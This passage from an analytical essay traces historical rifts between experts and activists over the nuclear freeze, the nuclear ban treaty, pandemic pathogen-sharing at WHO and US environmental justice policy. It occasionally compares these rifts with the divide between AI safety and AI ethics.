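In January 1983 the Academy held a three-day meeting of freeze supporters, specialists, government officials and public interest group leaders. The Academy hoped to resolve some of their differences, identify the essential issues and agree on further work. The meeting produced a book of proceedings but does not seem to have brought the two sides much closer. The Democratic Party put the freeze in its 1984 platform, yet Forsberg complained that its leaders still took the advice of the experts who opposed it and gave the movement only "lip service". She was not a neutral witness, but her account fits the disagreement reading, on which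 a meeting can clarify a dispute over aims without ending it.

### Meyer's cycle

The sociologist Meyer's theory is that experts join with activists when they stop trusting officials. In ordinary times experts disagree, but each faction trusts officials to listen to it and avoid gross mistakes. A new weapon, a failed treaty or a breakdown in talks can destroy that trust. The experts who have lost the argument inside government then appeal to the public, more from desperation, Meyer thinks, than from faith in democracy. He takes the idea from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who observed that the losers of a fight have an interest in bringing in more people.

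Activists who have worked unnoticed for years now have an audience and some respectable allies, and a mass movement forms around a short, simple demand. Officials respond by softening their language and resuming arms control. The danger then appears to be managed, the coalition struggles to agree on what to ask for next, and most people leave the movement. Policy returns roughly to where it was before the crisis, although some gains last.

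The theory implies that the alliance is temporary. Experts who lost access join to regain it, so they have achieved much of their aim once officials readmit them, but the activists still have not got the end to the arms race that they wanted.

The atomic scientists of 1945 fit the first half of the cycle well. That June, a group led by James Franck warned the US government of an arms race and urged it to demonstrate the bomb before using it on Japan. The government ignored them. Scientists from the bomb project later founded what became the Federation of American Scientists, which lobbied politicians and tried to educate the public. But public interest faded within a few years because Americans came to fear the Soviet Union more than nuclear war.

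The freeze fits Meyer's account less neatly. It began with the failure of a treaty, but Forsberg had chosen never to work in government, so she had not lost an argument there. Pacifist groups were already calling for a moratorium when she spoke to them. Roger Molander is a better example. He worked on nuclear weapons at the National Security Council under Nixon, Ford and Carter before he founded Ground Zero, an organisation that taught the public about nuclear war. In April 1982 it held events in 650 communities. Many other specialists never joined the movement, even with Reagan in office, so a loss of influence does not automatically turn experts into allies.

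### Reagan's return to negotiation

Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983, but in 1987 he signed the INF treaty with it, eliminating a class of medium-range missiles. Wittner makes the strongest case that the freeze movement helped change Reagan's course.

The movement worried the White House. David Gergen, Reagan's communications director, recalled that many colleagues saw it as "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program". An interdepartmental group that included the CIA and the Pentagon sent officials around the country to argue against the movement. In a memo of 16 April 1982 that Maar found in the Reagan archives, the aide Red Cavaney warned that neutralising the movement completely would be "exceedingly difficult" and advised against mocking its supporters. The next day Reagan said on the radio that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never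 be fought", and told people who protested against nuclear war that he was with them.

Some of Reagan's aides saw a change of language as a substitute for a change of policy. One argued that adopting the movement's vocabulary would help the administration "win the propaganda battle". In March 1983 Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against missiles. Forsberg and Maar both think it took momentum from the freeze movement because it offered frightened people an alternative. Congress also supported the movement more readily in words than in action. The House of Representatives narrowly rejected a freeze resolution in 1982 and passed one by a large majority in May 1983, but three weeks later it voted for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. Forsberg said that vote "tore up the freeze movement".

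Other historians give the movement less credit. Maar disagrees with Paul Lettow and with Martin and Annelise Anderson, who argue that Reagan had long wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and did not need protesters to persuade him. One of Reagan's remarks supports both views. In the autumn of 1983 he told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if arms control "remains an issue" he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. The idea was bold enough to horrify Shultz, which suggests conviction, but Reagan tied its timing to public pressure.

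Williams (2026), in *On Theories of Change*, describes a similar argument over Greenham Common in England, where women camped from 1981 to protest against American cruise missiles. The missiles arrived in 1983 and left between 1989 and 1991 under the INF treaty. Many of the women believe they helped bring about the treaty. Most empirical research credits the improved security environment and the trust that Reagan built with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, though Williams allows that both explanations may be true. Gorbachev said his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations. A politician might say that to flatter his audience, and an American official might deny the protesters' influence to take the credit, so Meyer distrusts memoirs and looks for policy changes that are hard to explain without the protests.

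The order of events helps a little. Reagan softened his language in 1982, when the movement was near its height, and began to stress negotiations in early 1984, before it collapsed. Both changes fit Meyer's cycle. The treaty came three years later, after Gorbachev had taken power and when, as Forsberg noted, the movement "appeared to have gone home". The protests probably made it politically harder for Reagan to refuse to negotiate, but the treaty also required a Soviet leader willing to make concessions, which the protests could not bring about.

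Wittner goes further and writes that the campaign had achieved its goals by the early 1990s. His own account partly contradicts this, because he also says that Reagan made sure the two countries never negotiated a freeze. They cut their arsenals deeply after both had spent years building new types of weapon.

### The merger with SANE

In 1987 the freeze campaign merged with SANE, the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, which had opposed nuclear testing since 1957. The merged organisation became Peace Action, which Wittner in 2010 called the largest grassroots peace and disarmament organisation in the United States. That makes the merger one of the more lasting repairs among the movements considered so far.

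The merger of SANE and the freeze campaign was also one of the easier ones. SANE had long divided the work with more radical groups. In its early years it used conventional politics while the Committee for Non-violent Action broke the law, so the two avoided competing. By the 1980s SANE and the freeze campaign wanted much the same thing, and neither had excluded the other from anything. Meyer expects groups to stress their differences when money and members are scarce, but these two joined forces as public interest fell. The merger did nothing to reconcile activists with arms-control specialists, because both partners were on the activist side.

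Forsberg disputed that the movement had died. Her institute's directory listed 5,000 local peace groups in 1986, up from a few hundred in the late 1970s, and the next edition would list more than 7,000. The number of groups is weak evidence of how many people still turned up, but it suggests that a movement can leave organisations behind when the crowds go. Meyer considers such organisations essential for the next time an opportunity arises.

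Forsberg had never been an insider, but President George H. W. Bush's administration later consulted her on nuclear policy, which is close to what Meyer's theory predicts for an expert.

### Who counts as an expert

Specialists have higher status than activists and have defended that distinction. Reagan objected to the freeze partly because, he said, only he had "all the facts necessary" to reduce the danger. The columnist Russell Baker replied in 1982 that nuclear strategy was no harder to understand than economics, and Reagan had just urged every voter to have an opinion on that. Baker wrote that people lose respect for economists when they lose their own jobs, but that nobody would be around to correct the strategists after a nuclear war.

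Carol Cohn, a feminist scholar, studied this boundary from the inside. In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987) she described spending a summer among nuclear strategists. Their lectures were full of sexual imagery, such as "deep penetration" and "spasm attacks", but she came to think that the abstraction of the language mattered more. When she asked questions in ordinary English, they treated her as ignorant or simple-minded. They took her seriously once she learned the jargon, but she found that it had no good way to talk about what bombs do to people, so she could not use it to state her objection.

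Cohn's account is a problem for anyone who hopes to end a rift by inviting challengers in, since those admitted may stop sounding like challengers. It rests on one person's experience in one setting, but three decades later *The "Consensual Straitjacket"* (Hurlburt, Weingarten and colleagues, 2019) reported something similar from interviews with 23 women who had worked on nuclear policy in the US government since the 1970s. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, said newcomers had to master both the orthodoxy and the technical details "before you could have an opinion". The report takes its title from her phrase for the result.

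The women also described a division among the specialists. Those who planned how to deter or fight a nuclear war formed a closed, mostly male group known as the priesthood. Arms control and non-proliferation, which means stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, were much more open to women and to new ideas but had less prestige. A mentor told Elaine Bunn, who rose to a senior post at the Pentagon, that nobody would take her seriously unless she learned "the hard side" of the work, such as targeting. Arms controllers could look like outsiders to the planners, even though they looked like insiders to the freeze movement.

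Few women reached the top. According to Gender Champions' *Why Are We Excluding Women from Matters of War and Peace?*, between the 1970s and 2019 women held 11 of 68 senior nuclear posts at the State Department (16%) and 13 of 109 in another count of such jobs (12%). A count published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation found that women wrote only 9% of the articles on nuclear weapons in leading policy journals in 2009. Women of color were rarer still. Bonnie Jenkins, later an ambassador, was the only one on the professional staff of her division at the government's arms-control agency.

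In activism, by contrast, women had led the protests against fallout, the nuclear freeze campaign and the peace camp at Greenham Common, where 30,000 women and children once surrounded the base. Several of the 23 interviewees thought campaign groups more welcoming than government, but they also complained that the association between women and peace made colleagues doubt their seriousness. Donald Regan, Reagan's chief of staff, said before a summit with Gorbachev that women would not understand "throw-weights", the loads that missiles can carry. A woman, Rozanne Ridgway, was the lead American negotiator at all five summits between the two leaders.

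The interviews cannot show that a demographic line caused the rift. Hurlburt and colleagues spoke to women who had built careers in the field, which leaves out most of the women the field drove away. They did not interview a matching group of men or activists. Ploughshares Fund, which funded the report, gives grants to increase the number and influence of women in nuclear policy and believes this will produce more peaceful policies. Many interviewees disagreed. "We don't soften policy by adding estrogen," one said. But they did report that mixed-gender groups questioned assumptions more freely. Their best example was the destruction of Syria's chemical weapons aboard a ship in 2014. A man came up with the idea, but it got through the Pentagon because a few women championed it.

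Appointments since then offer a rough test of whether different people in the same posts would settle the argument with the activists. The Biden administration chose women for four senior nuclear posts, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation described the choices as historic. By 2024 the administration's officials were nonetheless warning that the United States might have to deploy more weapons, because the Russian, Chinese and North Korean arsenals were growing. A few appointments could not have changed those countries' plans, but the episode gives little support to the idea that new people would settle the argument.

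Funding may also divide experts from activists. In a 2022 article, *No such thing as a free donation?*, Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas found that many leading foreign policy think tanks accept money from companies that make nuclear weapons or from governments that rely on them. They argued that donors seldom have to censor anyone openly, because analysts learn to avoid some subjects and institutions hire people whose views will cause no trouble. Critics of the AI industry make the same complaint about companies that employ safety researchers. The argument is plausible, but the effect of funding on opinion is hard to isolate, since a weapons company may be paying an analyst who would have believed in deterrence anyway.

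### The ban treaty

The latest rift concerns a treaty that tries to ban nuclear weapons outright. The dispute goes back to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and in return the five recognised nuclear powers promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament, with no deadline.

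In 2010 the NPT's members agreed on a 64-point plan, and by 2012 a group of governments and campaigners had decided that the nuclear powers were carrying it out too slowly. Norway, Mexico and Austria then each hosted a conference on what nuclear weapons do to people, where survivors of bombings and tests gave evidence. Many of the campaigners belonged to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which grew out of a physicians' movement that had won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. In 2017 most of the world's governments adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize. The treaty took effect in 2021 and has more than 70 members, none of which has nuclear weapons.

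Williams sees a dispute between two theories of change. The nuclear powers and their allies believe in a *step-by-step approach*, in which relations between rivals improve, each side's military planners conclude that they need fewer weapons, diplomats negotiate a treaty with inspections, and governments carry it out. The powerful states drive this process, and security comes first. The ban treaty's supporters want *delegitimisation*. They try to stigmatise owning nuclear weapons by describing them as a humanitarian outrage instead of a source of safety and by making them illegal in a treaty. Over time, the ban would become law that binds every country. Campaigners and states without nuclear weapons can start this process without waiting for the nuclear powers.

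Williams argues that history favours the first theory. The American stockpile fell to 3,748 warheads in 2023, 88% below its 1967 level, and most of the cuts came with the end of the Cold War. Those cuts followed a change in relations between governments, and inspections let each side trust the results.

The step-by-step approach has a weaker record on abolition. The 1990s were about as favourable to disarmament as international politics gets, yet all five recognised nuclear powers still had nuclear weapons at the end of the decade. Williams accepts that total elimination would need a fundamental change, such as one brought about by a major war or crisis. Some smaller steps have also stalled. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where governments were supposed to negotiate an end to the production of bomb material, has not adopted a programme of work since 2009. Beatrice Fihn, who led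 ICAN when it won the Nobel Prize, argued that the NPT left a legal gap by allowing five states to keep their weapons, and that the ban closes it. A rule can come before compliance, as supporters of the ban say happened with landmines.

There is little evidence so far that nuclear weapons are being delegitimised. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, and Russia has made repeated nuclear threats since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Rafael Grossi, the head of the UN's nuclear watchdog, said in 2025 that people now discussed using smaller nuclear weapons as if it were permissible, when this had once been "quite taboo". Critics add that stigma can put pressure on democracies but has little effect on Russia or China. Defenders of the treaty can answer that norms take decades to form and that a weakening taboo is a reason to reinforce it.

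The monograph comes from the nuclear establishment. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, published it in February 2026, and Williams has served on advisory boards for the Pentagon and the State Department. She says she wants to give the American side of a history that the treaty's supporters have mostly written, and she draws on interviews with US officials and her own attendance at the three conferences. Her perspective matters most where the two sides disagree about facts. For example, the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt writes that the nuclear states boycotted the conferences and the treaty talks, but Williams denies that they coordinated a boycott.

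There is also some reason to doubt her claim that both sides want disarmament. American presidents of both parties have endorsed the goal, but a government that expects the right conditions never to arrive can endorse it without ever having to act on it. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said in 2023 that nuclear weapons were the only possible response to some threats to his country. If governments like his do not want to disarm under any realistic conditions, the dispute is about goals, and a better account of the steps toward disarmament will not resolve it.

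The old status divide only roughly fits this rift. The challengers have credentials, since they include physicians, academics, and dozens of governments with diplomats and UN votes. But they don't have nuclear weapons, and only the states that do can dismantle them.

### Without New START

New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. The 2010 treaty had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, with inspections, although Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. China, which never had such limits, may have 1,000 warheads by 2030.

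The NPT was already in trouble. Its 2015 review conference failed to reach consensus because governments disagreed over a proposed Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and the 2022 conference failed over Russian attacks on Ukrainian nuclear power plants. The ban treaty caused neither failure. Relations worsened again in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, an NPT member, and Iran halted international inspections. Diplomats approached the 2026 conference, due that spring, with the main example of arms control gone.

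Step-by-step supporters can say that these events confirm their theory, since disarmament has stopped as security has worsened. Supporters of the ban can reply that a theory that makes disarmament wait for safer times offers nothing in dangerous ones. Williams thinks the camps could still cooperate. The United States would lead in reducing the risk of nuclear war, and the ban's supporters would press every state, including Russia and China, to keep its existing promises. Neither camp would have to abandon its theory, so this is a more modest repair than the one the Academy attempted in 1983.

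Meyer's cycle suggests that the collapse of arms control should lead the defeated experts to appeal to the public again, as they did when SALT II failed in 1980. But it doesn't predict how long this will take, and the public may not listen. In August 2023, months after Russia suspended New START and weeks after the film *Oppenheimer* came out, activists marched to the plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that makes parts for American nuclear weapons. Meyer could make out no more than a couple of dozen people in their photographs.

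## Health security and global health equity

Unlike anti-nuclear activists, who have mostly wanted a say in decisions that experts make without them, poor countries already have votes at the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency. Even so, they have argued with rich countries for twenty years over who gets vaccines when a new disease spreads, and their best bargaining tool has been their control over samples of the virus.

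### Two regimes

In *Further reflections on “Two Regimes of Global Health”*, published in *Humanity*, the anthropologist Andrew Lakoff divides global health into two projects that officials tend to blur together. *Global health security* prepares for outbreaks that have not happened yet but could cripple the systems a society depends on. *Humanitarian biomedicine* treats diseases people already have, in places such as sub-Saharan Africa and Haiti where public health services work badly.

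Lakoff's main criticism of health security is that its surveillance is global but its responses are national, with drug stockpiles, vaccine contracts and spare hospital beds in rich countries. Humanitarian biomedicine crosses borders to treat individuals, but it relies on donors who respond to emergencies, so it struggles to keep treating chronic illness once they lose interest. Health security planners, by contrast, lose credibility when a predicted catastrophe turns out to be mild.

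During the swine flu pandemic of 2009, governments spent billions of euros on a disease that proved less deadly than seasonal flu, and critics accused WHO of helping drug companies to exaggerate the threat. Lakoff thinks the critics missed the point, because rich countries had spent years preparing for H5N1, a deadly bird flu, and no prudent minister could have held back once a new virus set those plans in motion. If swine flu had been as bad as people feared, the scandal would have been that most of the world had no stockpiles or contracts, and that humanitarian organisations could not treat everyone left out.

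Few precedents resemble the AI split so closely. In both, one side worries about a possible catastrophe and the other about people suffering now, and critics accuse the first side of hype that suits an industry. But nobody doubts that pandemics happen, whereas many people in AI ethics put the chance of losing control of AI near zero. Campaigners for health equity also want a fair share of the protection against pandemics, while AI ethics researchers seldom ask for a share of AI safety's work. Finally, the health dispute is mainly between governments, which can make binding agreements with each other.

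### Indonesia withholds its viruses

For half a century, WHO's laboratories had analysed samples of new flu viruses every year, most of them from Asia. In late 2006 Indonesia, which H5N1 had hit hard, stopped sending its samples. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) links the decision to an Australian company's development of a vaccine from a strain that Indonesia had given to WHO. WHO also acknowledged that patent applicants had claimed modified versions of shared samples without the supplying countries' consent. Indonesia complained that poor countries provided the viruses for free and that companies in rich countries turned them into patented products the poor countries could not afford.

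The refusal endangered Indonesians as well as foreigners, because scientists need fresh samples to track a virus and keep diagnostic tests accurate. The 2007 article *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* called the refusal "distressing and potentially dangerous".

It also got more attention than experts' earlier warnings that developing countries would receive little vaccine in a pandemic. In March 2007 the United States and Japan offered $18 million to help six developing countries, including Indonesia, build vaccine factories and a stockpile, but Indonesia did not change its position. In May the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, asked the director-general to set up an international stockpile of H5N1 vaccine and to draft standard terms for sharing viruses. Indonesia resumed sending some samples in September, although the two sides had not settled the main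 dispute.

Indonesia had a plausible legal case. No treaty required countries to share samples, and WHO's 1969 health regulations did not cover flu. Indonesia also drew on the Convention on Biological Diversity, which lets a country demand consent and a share of the benefits when outsiders use its genetic resources. Fidler finds this argument weak because the convention mainly protects resources that communities have cultivated and want to conserve, whereas H5N1 had invaded Indonesia and everyone wanted to eradicate it.

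New regulations that took effect in June 2007 required governments to give WHO "public health information" about dangerous outbreaks. The United States thought this included virus samples, with no conditions attached. Others replied that information means facts, not physical samples. Fidler sets out one interpretation under which countries must share samples for tracking a disease but may still bargain over the vaccines. In practice the same sample can be used for both tracking and vaccine development, so a country that hands it over for tracking loses most of its bargaining power unless recipients must first sign an agreement.

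### The 2011 exchange

WHO's members agreed on a contract in May 2011. The exchange in WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* works in five steps:

1. A country that finds a flu virus with pandemic potential sends samples to laboratories in WHO's flu network, and an electronic system tracks where the samples go.
2. The laboratories report their findings to the country. They also prepare viruses suitable for making vaccines and offer them to manufacturers and to member states' laboratories at the same time.
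3. A company that receives material from the network signs a contract with WHO. A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two of six commitments, listed below.
4. Companies that use the network jointly pay half its running costs. The network cost about $56.5 million in 2010, so their share was about $28 million a year.
5. WHO directs the products and the money to countries that need them. Its first target was a stockpile of 150 million doses of H5N1 vaccine, with 50 million to contain the first outbreaks and 100 million for developing countries without an adequate supply, divided by population.

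The standard contract from WHO offers these six commitments:

- donate at least 10% of pandemic vaccine output as it leaves the factory
- reserve at least 10% of that output for WHO at affordable prices
- donate an agreed number of antiviral treatments
- reserve an agreed number of antiviral treatments at affordable prices
- license technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms
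- license it without royalties

WHO can accept anything from 5% to 20% on the first two options. A vaccine maker can also choose the two licensing options and promise no doses. Governments promised only to "urge" manufacturers to fill the stockpile and to charge poorer countries less. The contracts cover physical samples, but the framework left the handling of genetic sequences for later discussion. That gap matters more now that scientists can design vaccines from a sequence alone.

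The framework has nevertheless lasted. According to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*, more than 100 signed contracts had by December 2025 secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine output, up to 5 million courses of antivirals and 250,000 diagnostic kits. Companies had paid $350 million, and 86 countries had received support. *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos* (2026) calls the framework the only functioning system of its kind in public health. But no flu pandemic has yet tested whether manufacturers and their host governments will release doses while people in those countries are still waiting.

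### Covid-19 and the Pandemic Agreement

The framework covers only flu, so it gave WHO no claim on Covid-19 vaccines. The scandal Lakoff had imagined for swine flu then happened with Covid-19. Even CEPI, which funds vaccines against epidemics and so belongs to the security side, says that inequity "characterized the response to COVID-19". The Petrie-Flom Center's *Casualties of Preparedness* argues that the pandemic showed how health security systems start up when a disease reaches or threatens rich countries.

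The imbalance predates the emergency. High-income and upper-middle-income countries used about 97% of the world's seasonal flu vaccines in 2022. Manufacturers build their factories to meet that yearly demand, which largely determines how much pandemic flu vaccine they can make. Countries that buy little seasonal vaccine therefore give companies little reason to build factories nearby.

WHO's members spent more than three years negotiating a treaty to do better, and the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Developing countries won one of their main requests, a fixed share of production from each participating manufacturer. During a pandemic, the companies would aim to provide WHO with 20% of their output, at least half of it free and the rest at affordable prices. That is nearly twice the share secured by the flu contracts.

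Developing countries got less on patents and manufacturing know-how. Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025) reports that technology transfer was the last point in dispute, after more than 24 hours of continuous talks on the final day. Some governments wanted transfers to be strictly voluntary, while others wanted stronger obligations. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, rich countries secured discretionary wording to protect their industries' technology. The text still lets governments use the exceptions in TRIPS, the world trade agreement on intellectual property, and leaves room for compulsory measures if voluntary negotiations fail.

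Other duties are similarly weak. WHO (2025) asks each country to strengthen its health system "within the means and resources at its disposal", and repeats the phrase "as appropriate" throughout. One of the firmer articles requires governments to adopt policies on access conditions for the medical research they fund, such as affordable prices or licences for manufacturers in developing countries, but lets them choose the conditions. Third World Resurgence, a magazine that takes the developing countries' side, concluded that the Agreement relies heavily on voluntary commitments, except for one annex, which negotiators still have not finished.

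### The unfinished annex

The annex covers pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). It would do for other dangerous pathogens what the 2011 framework does for flu. Countries cannot sign the Agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and the Agreement takes effect only after 60 countries ratify it, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. Negotiators had not finished the annex by May 2026 and extended their deadline by a year.

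Two proposals are under consideration, and Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, finds that they have much in common. Both would set up a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO, approve certain databases, give each sample an identifier that stays with it and its sequence, and bind users by contract. Under the African countries' *federated model*, samples and raw data would stay with countries and regional centres, and manufacturers would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before getting access. The European Union's *hybrid model* would connect existing laboratories and databases through common rules and allow several kinds of access.

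The hardest argument is over when users should take on obligations and how much to settle in advance. In December 2025 more than 80 countries submitted draft standard contracts. The alternative is an annex that sets minimum requirements and leaves WHO to negotiate with each manufacturer later. The EU and other industrialised countries warned that imposing obligations on everyone from the earliest stage of research would slow science, burden small companies and drive users to other sources. The EU's chief negotiator called the developing countries' position a "transactional approach". In September Indonesia replied for the Group for Equity, an alliance of 33 countries, that it was normal to want to know what each side had committed to (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*).

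Love (2026), who also wants fair access, objects in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that samples no longer give countries reliable leverage, because a company can often get the same pathogen elsewhere and nobody can easily prove which sequence it used. Love would impose the duty to share when a company seeks approval to sell its product, since governments have power over manufacturers at that point. But the most valuable markets are in rich countries, so poor countries would again depend on rich governments to enforce the duty.

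Pakistan's delegate gave a different answer in November (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The delegate argued that a pathogen's availability somewhere does not guarantee timely, lawful and traceable access to it, and that countries will share faster if they can see what they get in return. The argument is strongest in the first days of an outbreak, when the affected country may have the only samples.

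The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November with progress on both access and benefits but no agreement, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Negotiators plan three more rounds between January and March 2027 and hope to submit a finished text to the Assembly in May. They also have to decide whether to exclude influenza viruses, a question marked for further consultation in a draft quoted in Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026).

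### Does preparedness protect poor countries?

Advocates of health security reply that the contrast is misleading because preparing for pandemics protects everyone. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told negotiators in November that a threat anywhere can become a threat everywhere. Poor countries usually have fewer hospital beds and less money to survive a pandemic, so they may gain most from stopping one early. Preparedness money also pays for things people use in ordinary years. The head of Egypt's drug regulator credits support from the flu framework with helping the agency become the first in Africa to reach a high WHO standard for both vaccines and medicines. WHO chose that testimonial, but better laboratories and regulators have uses beyond flu.

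This is a good argument for global surveillance, but a weaker one for leaving the response to each country. An early warning helps a government that can buy vaccines more than one that cannot. The appeal to self-interest also fails when a disease is unlikely to spread abroad. In a paper summarised by Medical Xpress (2023), critics argue that health security concentrates on infections that worry rich populations and neglects hunger and economic insecurity, which mostly harm poor ones. They call this "neo-colonial" health security and contrast it with universal health security.

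Raising an alarm is also not enough to stop an outbreak. In November 2026, WHO kept its international emergency declaration in force for an Ebola epidemic that had lasted more than six months. International Health Policies' *IHP news 907* (2026) reported that cases had more than doubled in three months.

### Who runs each side, and what bargaining settled

Rich governments and the drug industry hold most of the money and manufacturing capacity on the security side. Humanitarian medicine depends on donors, who are often in the same rich countries. The governments that argue for equity vary in wealth and power. The Group for Equity includes China, India and Brazil as well as Bangladesh. *Understanding the expectations, positions and ambitions of LMICs during pandemic treaty negotiations* notes that Brazil and Namibia both have benefit-sharing laws, but that Brazil's research and drug production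 give it a stronger negotiating position. A country that can make its own vaccines needs donated doses less and can do more with a licence.

The same officials often work on both health security and equity. The French diplomat Anne-Claire Amprou, who became co-chair of the annex talks in November, represents France at the Pandemic Fund, which pays for preparedness, and at the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. She also chairs the board of Unitaid, which works to widen access to treatment. The dispute has continued despite these overlapping careers and the leadership of an African director-general, Tedros of Ethiopia, who has led WHO since 2017. It is mainly about what governments and companies will bind themselves to do.

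Bargaining between states has limited the rift but not ended it. Rich countries now accept that access and benefits stand "on an equal footing", in the Agreement's words, but they resist fixed obligations, much as they did over payments for loss and damage from climate change. The flu bargain has held for fifteen years because each side still gets something from it. But it is under some strain, as shown by drug companies' demand in November 2026 for an audit of WHO's flu programme.

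Indonesia could force a negotiation because it had something that rich countries needed and could not easily get elsewhere. AI ethics researchers have no obvious equivalent to withhold from AI companies.

The bargain also leaves out much of what Lakoff meant by humanitarian biomedicine. Diplomats are negotiating fair shares of products for the next pandemic, which is a question of equity within health security. Someone with tuberculosis today may benefit from a better laboratory, but the annex will not guarantee them treatment.

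## Environmental justice in US federal policy

Environmental justice activists in the United States also won official recognition, but mostly through *executive orders*, which are a president's written instructions to federal agencies. A later president can revoke these orders, whereas drug companies that use WHO's flu network are bound by contracts. The most important order lasted almost 31 years, until Donald Trump revoked it on the second day of his second term.

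### What the government promised

In 1992 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened an environmental justice office, which gave polluted communities technical help and small grants. A year later EPA added an advisory council, with members from community groups, industry, universities, tribes and state governments. Richard Moore, SWOP's director at the time of the 1990 letters, later chaired it. The council could only advise EPA.

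President Clinton extended the policy to the whole government in February 1994 with Executive Order 12898, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Actions To Address Environmental Justice in Minority Populations and Low-Income Populations* (1994). Each agency had to identify and address the "disproportionately high and adverse" effects of its work on minority and low-income people, write a strategy, and open its decisions to more of the public. These duties applied only as far as was practicable and existing law allowed, so the order gave agencies no new powers over polluters.

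The order gave residents no new powers either. Its last clause, printed in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1994), limits it to improving the "internal management of the executive branch" and rules out any right enforceable in court. If EPA ignored the order when it approved an incinerator, neighbours could complain to the agency or the White House but could not sue for breach of the order.

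Some people got a hearing indirectly, because a court could check whether an agency's discussion of environmental justice was reasonable if it appeared in an impact study that another law required. A federal appeals court did so in 2004 over a new runway at Boston's Logan Airport, and sided with the agency. The Civil Rights Act bars recipients of federal money from discriminating by race, but since a 2001 Supreme Court ruling, private citizens can sue under that part of the Act only if the discrimination was intentional, which few people who live beside a dump can prove.

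President Biden issued two more orders. The first, Executive Order 14008 of January 2021, created Justice40. The Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14008, Tackling the Climate Crisis at Home and Abroad* describes Justice40 as a goal of directing at least 40% of federal climate and environmental investment to disadvantaged communities. Officially, the 40% referred to the benefits of certain programmes, which are harder to measure than spending. For example, a new rail line might run through a poor district but mostly carry commuters from a rich one. Agencies that missed the goal faced no penalty.

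The second, Executive Order 14096, *Revitalizing Our Nation's Commitment to Environmental Justice for All* (Federal Register, 2023), dealt with the combined effect of several sources of pollution on one place, and with gaps in health data that hide the damage. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration Environmental-Justice-Related Executive Orders*, the order also directed agencies to consider environmental justice in their environmental reviews. Like Clinton's order, it created no right to sue.

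Presidents can issue such orders, and withdraw their predecessors', without a vote in Congress. Congress gave the policy a firmer basis in 2022, when the Inflation Reduction Act set aside $3 billion for environmental and climate justice, $2.8 billion of it for grants to local governments, tribes and nonprofits. In *Green & Healthy Home Initiatives, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a federal judge in Maryland called the statute "specific, and mandatory" because it ordered EPA to spend the money on projects that benefit disadvantaged communities. To run the programme, EPA merged its environmental justice office with its civil rights office and a centre for resolving disputes. The merger gave this work an office equal in rank to the agency's other main offices for the first time, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Eliminated Office of Environmental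 Justice and External Civil Rights* (2025).

### Thirty years of weak results

Clinton's order changed much less than its wording promised. The political scientist David Konisky (2015) edited *Failed promises*, a volume on how the order had affected permits, pollution standards and public participation. In The Conversation, he summed up the contributors' verdict as "far too little has been achieved". One chapter, Gauna's (2015) *Federal Environmental Justice Policy in Permitting*, found some reason for optimism in EPA's then-recent plans to consider unequal effects when issuing permits.

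GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the same order in 2019. Sixteen agencies had promised in 2011 to write environmental justice plans, update them and report on progress. The Center for Progressive Reform's *The GAO's New Environmental Justice Report* notes that some never wrote a plan, others stopped updating theirs, and many plans had no measurable goals.

EPA also spent very little on community groups. Its environmental justice grants to them totalled a little over $28 million from 1994 to about 2020, according to E&E News' *EPA's biggest civil rights obstacle*. That is roughly $1 million a year nationwide, about what the Sierra Club spent on its own environmental justice programme in 2010. The 2022 law provided more than a hundred times that $28 million.

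Officials usually attribute the slow progress to a shortage of money, legal authority and analytical tools. In *From the Inside Out*, sociologist Jill Lindsey Harrison argues that agency culture also contributed. According to the University of Colorado Boulder (2020), she drew on more than 160 interviews, 89 of them with current or former agency staff, and over 50 hours of agency meetings. Some staff told her that unequal pollution was not their agency's concern or would take too many resources to address. Others thought that neutral officials should not consider race. Colleagues who worked on environmental justice described constant resistance.

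Many of these officials disagreed about their agency's purpose. A rule might cut a state's total pollution by a third but leave the air beside one refinery as dirty as before. That rule succeeds if the aim is to reduce pollution overall, but not if the aim is to protect the people who breathe the most of it. The Sierra Club board member who did not want "a social welfare organization" had made a similar objection. In both cases, a few specialists with the new goal joined an organisation that mostly kept its old one.

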